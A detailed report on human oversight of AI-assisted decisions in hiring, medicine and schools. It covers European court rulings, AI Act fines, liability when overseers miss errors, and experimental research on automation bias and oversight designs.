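Italian courts have required more than meaningful participation, though under different law. Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to place newly selected teachers and process transfer requests from existing ones. In 2016 the algorithm assigned thousands of teachers to the wrong places. As Biber recounts, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in April 2019 that the ministry had to explain the algorithm's rules in terms judges and citizens could understand. In September 2019 the administrative court of Lazio went further, holding that software may only assist with official decisions and can never fully replace a person's judgement, even if the software is perfectly accurate.

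Under the Amsterdam court's approach, a person has to make a real contribution to the decision, while the Lazio court expects that person to remain the main decision-maker. A state school in Italy that used software to mark exams and teachers to check the results might meet the Amsterdam requirement but fail the Lazio one. The Lazio ruling concerns public administration, so it does not directly help someone a private employer has rejected.

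### Two hundred rankings in an hour

Suppose a recruiter approves a tool's rankings of 200 applicants in one hour, about 18 seconds each, and the employer immediately rejects those near the bottom. No court has published a checklist for such a case, but the guidelines and rulings indicate what a court would examine.

The reviewer must have the *authority* to change the result. If a manager must approve every change, the manager has that authority, and a court would have to ask what the manager looked at.

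She also needs *access to the evidence*. The guidelines expect a reviewer to weigh factors other than the software's result, so she needs at least the CV and the job requirements. The fourth Uber driver's case suggests that hearing from the person also matters, although few employers could interview 200 applicants before rejecting most of them.

None of these rulings sets a minimum time for review. But *Better together*, a legal analysis of the AI Act (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), lists lack of time among the main objections to human oversight, along with over-reliance and lack of knowledge. Even if the recruiter is allowed to read every CV, 18 seconds is enough for little more than a score and a job title. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had about 48 seconds per CV and still largely followed a biased tool.

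Finally, a court may look for *actual changes* to the tool's output. Suppose the tool is wrong about 1% of applicants, and a careful recruiter who reviews 200 applicants an hour would notice half of the errors. In one hour she would encounter about two errors and miss both a quarter of the time, so an hour without changes proves little. After ten hours she would have encountered about 20 errors, and the chance of her missing all of them is roughly one in a million. An employer with no changes after 2,000 applicants would need to show that its tool was extraordinarily accurate.

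On these facts, a court that followed the Amsterdam ruling would probably call most of the approvals symbolic. Even if the recruiter had spent three minutes on each of the 20 hard cases and approved the easy ones automatically, the hard cases would have taken the whole hour and the other 180 applicants would have had no review. The Amsterdam court judged each driver's case separately, so the 20 careful reviews would not count for the other 180. For those applicants, the employer would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as explicit consent, and would have to offer human intervention to anyone who asked. Spending three minutes on each of the 200 applicants would take ten hours.

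### Can paperwork pass the test?

A company can describe a careful review without carrying one out. Uber won in 2021 because nobody challenged its account of protocols and unanimous votes. Even in 2023, the interview was enough to defeat the fourth driver's claim, although according to BDK Advokati the court did not ask whether the interview could have changed the result. An employer could conclude that a short scripted call before each dismissal and a form with a box marked "other factors considered" would be enough.

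Records make such a pretence harder to maintain. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a lack of evidence counts against the organisation and not the applicant. A log can show when the recruiter opened a file, how long she kept it open and what she changed, so it would reveal 200 approvals in an hour, whatever the written procedure required. A regulator could also compare her decisions with the tool's recommendations over several months, which a single applicant cannot do.

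But employers can manipulate records too, especially if they know which figure the regulator will check. Hennis suggests that reviewers should overrule the system often enough to prove that they can. If an employer turned this into a quota of 3%, a recruiter in a hurry might change six of her 200 results at random, even if most or all of them were correct. A regulator would have to read a sample of the changed and unchanged cases to see whether the recruiter had reasons for her decisions.

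A review can count as real under Article 22 and still be poor. The test is whether a person took a real part in the decision, and someone can do that without noticing that the software is biased. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment would probably have passed any test of real human involvement, yet the discriminatory tool still changed whom they chose.

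## Who is liable when the overseer misses an error?

An overseer can review a case properly and still miss the software's mistake. Suppose that in 2029 a hospital's software wrongly clears a woman's chest scan. The radiologist, who is the hospital's named overseer, looks at the images and agrees. A year later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan, and the patient now needs harsher treatment. Her care and lost earnings come to €400,000.

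Several laws determine who pays. The AI Act provides for fines, national law governs claims against the hospital and the doctor, and an EU directive governs claims against the software's manufacturer.

### Fines under the AI Act

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces Article 99 of the AI Act as amended in July 2026. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or, if it is a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a provider that neglects its duties, which include designing the system for oversight. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two figures. A hospital group with a turnover of €200 million could face a fine of up to €15 million, and a small clinic with a turnover of €4 million could face one of up to €120,000.

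A hospital would breach Article 26 if, for example, it appointed an overseer who had no training or no time to look at the scans, but not merely because the overseer missed a tumour. When setting a fine, the authority considers the harm, the hospital's precautions and whether it acted negligently.

Article 99 applies to "operators", a term that covers providers and deployers but not their employees. An authority therefore cannot fine a radiologist under Article 99 unless she is self-employed, in which case she is the deployer. If her turnover were €300,000, the fine would be at most €9,000. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a state school or public hospital might pay nothing.

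The patient receives none of this money. She can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the Act gives her no right to compensation. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but it doesn't help her because it covers only Annex III systems.

### Claims against the hospital

In most EU countries the patient would sue the hospital, since an employer is usually liable for harm that its staff negligently cause at work. She would not have to show that management did anything wrong. She could also argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for instance because it gave the radiologist too many scans to read or ignored reports that the software missed small tumours. A breach of Article 26 might support that argument, though it would not automatically make the hospital liable to her.

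The patient would normally have to prove that someone fell short of the required standard of care and that this caused her harm. In Germany, the court usually appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). The expert would consider what a competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances.

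A radiologist and the AI software she oversees may both miss a tumour. If the tumour was obvious, the software's result is unlikely to excuse her, because checking it was her job. If most careful radiologists would have missed the tumour, she was probably not negligent, and the patient may have no claim against her or the hospital.

The hardest case is a tumour that radiologists usually find when reading alone but miss when the software leaves it unmarked, as happened in the British mammography experiment. If a court decided that a careful radiologist searches every image as if she had no software, it would be treating a very common human reaction as negligence. If it accepted that reaction as normal, the patient would lose her claim because of software that was supposed to help her.

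### What the doctor herself may have to pay

The patient may also be able to sue the radiologist personally, but many countries limit what an employee finally pays. German labour courts generally require nothing from an employee for slight negligence, a share of the damage for ordinary negligence, and all or most of it for gross negligence. If a patient there sues an employed doctor directly, the doctor can ask her employer to cover anything beyond her share. In France, a patient harmed in a public hospital claims against the hospital, and the doctor pays only for personal fault that a court considers separable from her duties. Swedish employees pay only in exceptional circumstances.

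A self-employed radiologist has no employer to share the cost of a claim, so she depends on her insurance and should check whether it covers mistakes made with AI.

A doctor can also face professional discipline. Depending on the country, a medical regulator or professional court can reprimand her, restrict her work or take away her licence. It judges whether she met the standards of her profession, so it can discipline her even if the hospital or manufacturer has fully compensated the patient. Missing one tumour would rarely end her career, but habitually signing reports without looking at the images might.

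Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

### Claims against the manufacturer

The patient's claim against the manufacturer would fall under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). The patient has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

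A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed tumour does not prove a defect. If a manufacturer states that its software finds 95% of tumours of a certain kind, the software will miss one in twenty even when it works as described. The patient has a stronger case if the software finds only 80% in practice, or if the manufacturer knew that it performed poorly on images from older scanners and left this out of the instructions.

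She could hardly discover such facts alone. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by the law firm Reed Smith, the court can also require the manufacturer to present this evidence in an understandable form.

The directive also lets courts presume some of what the patient has to prove. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The design rules in Article 14 of the AI Act may well count as such safety rules, so a court could presume a defect in software that gave the radiologist no means of checking its results. If technical complexity still makes proof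 excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. Suppose a court finds that a software defect and the radiologist's negligence together caused €400,000 of harm, and considers the hospital 60% responsible. The manufacturer still owes the patient the full €400,000. National law may then let it recover €240,000 from the hospital, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that. Only her own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce her claim.

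In many countries, the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping this defence and that Finland will continue to exclude it.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Seven, including France, had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer, but courts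 must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

### The directive the EU abandoned

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. In a text published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission reported public concern that the "black box" effect could make it difficult for victims to prove fault and causation. Bauer (2026) records in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and that nothing has replaced it.

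The patient can manage without it, because an expert can reread her scan and she can claim against the manufacturer under the product directive. Its loss matters more to people whom software harms in other ways, such as a job applicant who cannot find out why a tool ranked her low.

### Contracts that pass the cost to the user

A vendor may write into its contract that the software only assists professionals and that the user is responsible for every decision. But under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, such as a patient.

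The clause can still determine who finally pays. If the hospital has promised to reimburse the vendor for all claims arising from clinical decisions, the vendor may pay the patient €400,000 and then try to recover the whole sum from the hospital, not just the hospital's 60% share. National contract law may limit such terms, but a hospital is better off checking for them before it signs. The vendor may also argue that its product was safe as described because the instructions required a radiologist to read every image, but that argument is weak if it advertised the software as a way to spend less time on each image.

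A hospital with enough bargaining power could instead ask the vendor to promise compensation. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models how large such a promise must be. If the hospital can prove a failure with probability *θ*, a promised payment *L* covers a loss *v* on average only when

*L* ≥ *v*/*θ*

If a loss of €100,000 can be proved half the time, the vendor would have to promise €200,000 for its expected payment to equal the loss. But courts in some countries may refuse to enforce a payment larger than the actual loss, and a small vendor may not have the money.

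### Is it safer for the doctor to agree?

Too few malpractice cases have involved medical AI to show how courts treat doctors who follow or reject its advice, so researchers have asked people to judge invented cases, beginning with Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They recruited 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read about a cancer patient for whom an AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the chosen dose always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

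Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and 248 German doctors, who stood in for court-appointed experts. The table gives the average ratings. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

| AI advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
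| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged a doctor more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. When the advice was unusual, the later study found no significant difference between accepting and rejecting it. A doctor who goes against both the software and ordinary practice is therefore in the weakest position. Among Americans, however, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 in 2023. The German doctors rated even the least popular decision well above the midpoint of the scale, so a German expert might criticise it without calling it negligent.

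Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found the bleed, almost 75% sided with the patient.

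When the radiologist and the software had both missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when participants learned how often the software's "no bleed" results were wrong. A lawyer defending a radiologist would therefore want the manufacturer's error rates, and the hospital should have them anyway to train its overseers.

A 2026 experiment by some of the same researchers varied how the radiologist worked. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who wrongly dismissed software's correct warning about a brain scan. When the radiologist had read the scan once, already knowing the software's result, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the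 result. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions.

Suppose one radiologist dismisses 100 warnings and is wrong twice, while another accepts 100 clear results and is also wrong twice. If all four patients sue and jurors decide as they did in Bernstein's experiment, the first radiologist can expect to lose an average of 1.5 cases and the second an average of 1. The first may have spared 98 patients unnecessary treatment, but jurors will not hear from those patients.

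When the software warns of a bleed, the doctor is legally safer acting on the warning. When it reports no bleed, agreeing is no riskier than reading the scan without software, at least in these experiments. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to go along with the software, since a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". If the doctor has any doubt, ordering another test is safer still, because a needless test seldom leads to a lawsuit. Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests.

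In the earlier checking model, a lawsuit increases the penalty for missing an error, which should encourage careful checking. But the penalty increases most when the doctor has overruled a warning, and she can avoid that larger penalty by following every warning without checking it. If she does overrule one, having read the scan independently first and written down her reasons should help her. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so the patient's lawyer may well learn about the warning.

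Participants in these experiments judged short written cases on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. Most American claims settle before trial, and European courts mostly decide such claims without juries.

### The rejected job applicant

Suppose a CV-ranking tool wrongly places a qualified applicant near the bottom of the list, and the recruiter overseeing it accepts the ranking. The applicant has lost a job but suffered no injury, property damage or data corruption, so the Product Liability Directive does not help her.

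If a hiring tool ranked an applicant low because of her sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, she can claim against the employer under equality law. In EU countries, once she has presented facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. It cannot defend itself by showing that the recruiter did not intend to discriminate. Those facts are hard for the applicant to find, since she sees only her own rejection.

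Article 86 of the AI Act gives some help to a person affected by an employer's AI-assisted decision. If the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, the employer must explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also claim compensation under the GDPR if the employer's breach of data protection law harmed her, for example through an unlawful automated decision.

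If a hiring tool merely misread an applicant's CV, the applicant may have no claim. Private employers are generally free to choose a weaker candidate by mistake, whether the mistake is a person's or a machine's. The recruiter who missed the error is unlikely to owe the applicant anything, although the employer may penalise the recruiter for it.

### Suing the company that made the hiring tool

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US case that began in 2023, job applicants are trying to hold a software vendor liable for discrimination. The case concerns AI tools that many large employers use to screen applicants. Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that the federal court in California let the claims continue because the applicants had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

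In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a nationwide collective action on age discrimination. The plaintiff, Mobley, could then notify people in a similar position and invite them to join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. According to HR Dive, Workday responded in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from "disparate impact", which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The judge, Rita Lin, disagreed with Workday.

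On 22 June 2026 Lin also ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She let the applicants pursue a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says that the allegations are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

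In the latest ruling, on 6 July 2026, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. On 1 June the judge ruled against the applicants, holding that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data and the company did not have to hand it over.

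The agency argument matters for oversight because a vendor cannot defeat such a claim at the outset just by pointing out that a human recruiter makes the final decision. Colorado's legislation goes further. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 state law divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases by how much each contributed. The EU has no similar EU-wide rule, and whether European applicants could sue the vendor under equality law would depend on their country.

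### The wrongly marked pupil

A pupil whose exam essay deserved 16 points but received 12 mainly needs a new mark. If she attends a state school, she can usually challenge the mark through an internal appeal and then in an administrative court. Courts are often reluctant to overrule an examiner's academic judgement, but they can check whether the marking followed the rules. She may therefore find it easier to show that nobody qualified assessed her essay than that it deserved four more points.

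Compensation is harder to obtain. A student who missed a university place has to prove that the correct mark would have won it. Equality and data protection law may help her as they help the job applicant, and Article 86 may entitle her to an explanation. In Germany, the state normally pays for harm caused by a state school teacher's breach of official duty, and can recover the money from the teacher only in cases of intent or gross negligence. Overlooking one wrong mark among hundreds would rarely count as gross negligence.

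### Does the blame fall on the person with the least control?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if she had little control over it. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

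One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it contained too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instrument they relied on misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with blocked filters. Early news reports nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error.

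Under European law, an employed radiologist, recruiter or teacher who makes an ordinary mistake will seldom bear much of the financial cost. The AI Act's fines fall on organisations, and employers pay for most mistakes by their staff. The Product Liability Directive holds the manufacturer fully liable to an injured patient even if the doctor was also at fault.

The pattern is easier to recognise in professional discipline, because a medical regulator can take away a doctor's licence but has no such power over the company that designed the software. It also fits self-employed doctors, who are liable as both overseer and deployer although they had no part in the design. Doctors interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* accepted that they remained responsible, but pointed out that they did not control how the systems worked.

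Blame may also fall on the clinician because her error can be easier to prove than a software defect. An expert can compare her report with the scan in an afternoon, while proving a defect may require the software's test data and months of argument. The directive's disclosure rules narrow this difference. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which examines the law in the UK and Ireland, found that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

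Experiments only partly support Elish's idea. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults aged 18 to 35 to judge a legal decision that had gone wrong. When the AI only organised documents, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7. When the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, the rating fell to 3.87. Participants took the reviewer's limited role into account but still gave her considerable responsibility. The AI's responsibility rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76, but an AI system cannot pay compensation.

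Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign blame when the law does not let them blame an AI. They asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as the deletion of a set of business files. About 36% blamed the AI itself in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

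Three participants each first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to its user and 15% to the AI. One later moved the AI's whole share to the company, and another divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and reduced the company's to 30%. Of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, 48 noticeably increased the user's share. Most of these increases only reflected a proportional division of the AI's share, but in 16 judgements the user received more than that. The users in these cases were not professional overseers, but the result suggests that initially blaming the AI does not reliably protect its user.

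## Can training or better design make the oversight work?

Liability law determines who pays when an overseer misses an error. To reduce missed errors, an employer can train its overseers or change how they work with the software.

### General courses on AI

AI literacy courses explain how AI systems work, where they tend to fail and how to use them sensibly. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a very short course on 36 final-year pupils at Estonian schools. Nineteen randomly chosen pupils spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The other 17 read only a brief introduction. All of them then attempted eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, and four of the suggestions were wrong.

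Pupils who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. But they also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19%. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. Their sensitivity (*d′*), which measures this ability, was about 0.4 when calculated from these averages, against 0.7 for the other group. They still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so a school that judged the lesson by a questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

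Longer courses may do better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop judged the correctness of a chatbot's answers more accurately than 40 who did not attend. The study measured only short-term effects. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course, but flawed advice still lowered their scores significantly, according to NEJM Clinician. That trial had no untrained group for comparison.

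A little knowledge of AI may even make people worse at overseeing it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In the largest, 9,000 people identified aircraft with advice from an AI. Those who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most relied on it most appropriately. The study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so other differences may explain the pattern. Still, an employer could meet the AI Act's literacy duty with a short course that leaves its staff overconfident.

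### Practice on one system's errors

Another kind of training teaches people where a particular system fails and lets them practise on examples. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people which multiple-choice questions they would trust a language model to answer. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail.

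The study had no control group, and seeing the questions twice may have helped participants. They also applied some lessons too widely. The share of the model's failures they anticipated rose from 13% to 87% on general knowledge but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they matched the moral questions to descriptions that did not fit.

Stringham and colleagues set out to explain an earlier experiment with similar training, which measured whether people gave more correct answers with the AI's help. People did when the AI recognised images, but not when a language model answered exam questions. A person may know that the model is probably wrong and still not know the right answer. This should matter less to a teacher who can mark the essay herself than to a recruiter guessing how someone will perform in a job.

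Better systems also have fewer error patterns to teach overseers. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%, so someone who had learned to recognise it perfectly would have been forewarned of only one error in nine. If a tool is wrong a third of the time on some type of question, most of its answers to that type are still right, so an overseer who knows the pattern can tell which outputs to check but not which to override.

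In a recruitment study covered by Romeo and Conti's review, 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had learned about its possible errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and more thorough checking was associated with better decisions. Stressing their responsibility made no significant difference. In another experiment in the review, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated it. In a test with 160 students who managed simulated uncrewed vehicles, feedback designed to adjust their trust did not help them recognise bad recommendations.

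A school could therefore have its teachers practise on old essays with agreed marks. Some of the tool's marks would be wrong and others would look odd but be right, and the school would score teachers on how well they judged both. The session could also include guidance on when to override the tool, which HR staff in the European study asked for. The school would have to repeat the session whenever the supplier changed the tool enough to change its errors.

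### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the overseer check the system's reasoning as well as its answer. Most of the evidence Romeo and Conti reviewed is discouraging. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the result, made 92 radiologists more accurate only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps made overdiagnosis more likely, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas. In a study of 41 people who screened chemotherapy prescriptions, none of four kinds of explanation made wrong recommendations noticeably easier to detect.

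The same happened in education. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions misled both groups, whether the AI gave only a label or added written reasons or highlighted text. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors decided wrongly in 66% of cases and the public in 76%.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared plainer and richer displays, using AI advice that was right in 75% of cases. With the plainest display, participants overrode 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the correct advice. With the richest, they overrode 35% and 23%. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell wrong advice from correct advice, hardly differed (about 0.3 and 0.4), so the richer display mainly made them more willing to agree. Because most of the advice was correct, this reduced mistaken decisions to accept or override from about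 38 to 33 in every 100, still more than the 25 that would have resulted from accepting all the advice.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* found that a display meant to make automation more transparent did not help people reject the automation's errors either. Participants followed 61% of the wrong recommendations with the display and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Explanations can help when they make an AI's output easier to check. In an experiment with 731 people solving mazes, which Romeo and Conti also describe, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. An essay-marking tool that points to the sentence behind each deducted mark lets the teacher check each deduction in seconds, while a fluent paragraph on the essay's "limited analytical depth" gives her more to read and another reason to agree with the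 tool.

### Recording a judgement first

If overseers write down their own mark or diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the AI has not influenced their opinion. In two experiments in the review, with 80 and 160 participants, people judged a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's assessment before making their own judgment were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

People who judge a case before seeing an AI's answer can still be misled by it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images, received feedback from an AI, and could then change their answers. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. If those effects held for a system that was wrong in 5% of cases, accuracy would rise by about 12.5 points on average but fall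 for the patients whose images the system misread.

Romeo and Conti describe a study in which doctors who judged a case before seeing the AI's answer tended to stick with their view when the AI disagreed, and could become too trusting of the AI when it agreed. Seeing the AI's answer first made doctors more accurate overall, but a wrong answer misled them more.

The main drawback is time, because the tool saves teachers no marking if they mark every essay before seeing its mark. A school could have teachers mark first for a random tenth of essays, while a hospital might have doctors read first only those scans in which a missed finding would be most dangerous. Reading first may also protect the doctor in court, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the software's result.

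*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends logging the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Once the correct diagnosis is known, the hospital can use this log to count how often the AI's result led the clinician to change a right decision to a wrong one, and how often it helped.

### Prompts that force reflection

Software can also be designed to make people think before they accept its advice. Psychologists call these designs cognitive forcing functions. In the main experiment that Romeo and Conti cite, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. The software showed its advice only on request, made them wait for it, or had them make their own choice first. When the advice was wrong, people followed it less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations or a display of the AI's uncertainty. When the advice was right,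 people did about equally well with either approach.

People liked the more effective designs less because those designs took more effort. The designs also gave the most help to people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need it least. An employer that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer could easily pick the one that leads to more mistakes. The results may also not hold at work, because participants were choosing ingredients in an experiment, while a recruiter approving the fiftieth application of the afternoon may have learned to click through a prompt without reading it.

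### Referring only the doubtful cases

Many systems can estimate how likely each output is to be right. An employer can use these estimates to send only the unclear cases to the overseer, as the German banks do with loan applications. The overseer then has more time for each case, and a larger share of those cases contain errors.

Suppose a tool gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and its overseer catches 70% of errors but overrides 10% of correct outputs. If she reviews every decision, the number of errors rises to 110, as calculated earlier. If the tool instead refers only its 200 least confident decisions to her, and 35 of those are wrong, she corrects about 24 or 25 errors and wrongly overrides 16 or 17 of the 165 correct decisions, so the total falls to 42. With the same skill, she now reduces errors because 17.5% of the outputs she sees are wrong, compared with 5% when she reviews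 everything, and her review helps only when that share is above 12.5%.

The other 15 errors pass without review because the tool was confident in those outputs. If the tool is overconfident about one group, such as applicants with foreign degrees, that group's cases may never reach the reviewer. An employer therefore also needs to check a random sample of the confident outputs.

Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for the overseer. In the experiment described earlier, which used questions an AI had answered with low confidence, people caught 39% of its errors and rejected 23% of its correct answers. On yes-or-no decisions, an overseer with those rates would reduce errors only if more than 37% of the referred outputs were wrong. Referral is better suited to a recruiter who can phone an applicant about an unclear CV than to one who can only reread it.

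### Planting known errors

Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and see who notices. A school could similarly add a few deliberately wrong marks to the AI marks a teacher reviews, and withdraw them before they counted.

The case for planting errors in an AI system's output rests mainly on how people behave when errors are rare. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI model hardly ever errs. Planted errors give the overseer more mistakes to find. They also let the employer measure what share she catches, without waiting for real errors to come to light. If the employer also adds marks it knows to be right, it can measure how often she wrongly flags them.

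Measuring how well a person catches errors takes many cases. A teacher who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured hit rate of 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. The planted errors must also resemble the errors the tool makes, because a teacher who spots every obviously wrong zero may still miss marks that are two points too low.

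Planting errors can also make people trust a tool too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people created diagrams with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. If a school's marking tool is wrong in 1% of cases and planted errors raise that to 10%, the teacher may treat it as a tool that is wrong 10% of the time and override too many correct marks. Telling her how many errors are planted could help preserve her trust, but it might also make the planted errors less effective at keeping her attentive.

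### A second reader

The effect of adding a second overseer depends on the rule for combining the two judgements. The table shows the results that would be expected for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions from a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, if each overseer catches 70% of errors, overrides 10% of correct outputs and makes mistakes independently of the other.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors remaining |
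|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| One overseer | 70% | 10% | 110 |
| Two, and either can override | 91% | 19% | 185 |
| Two, and both must agree to override | 49% | 1% | 35 |

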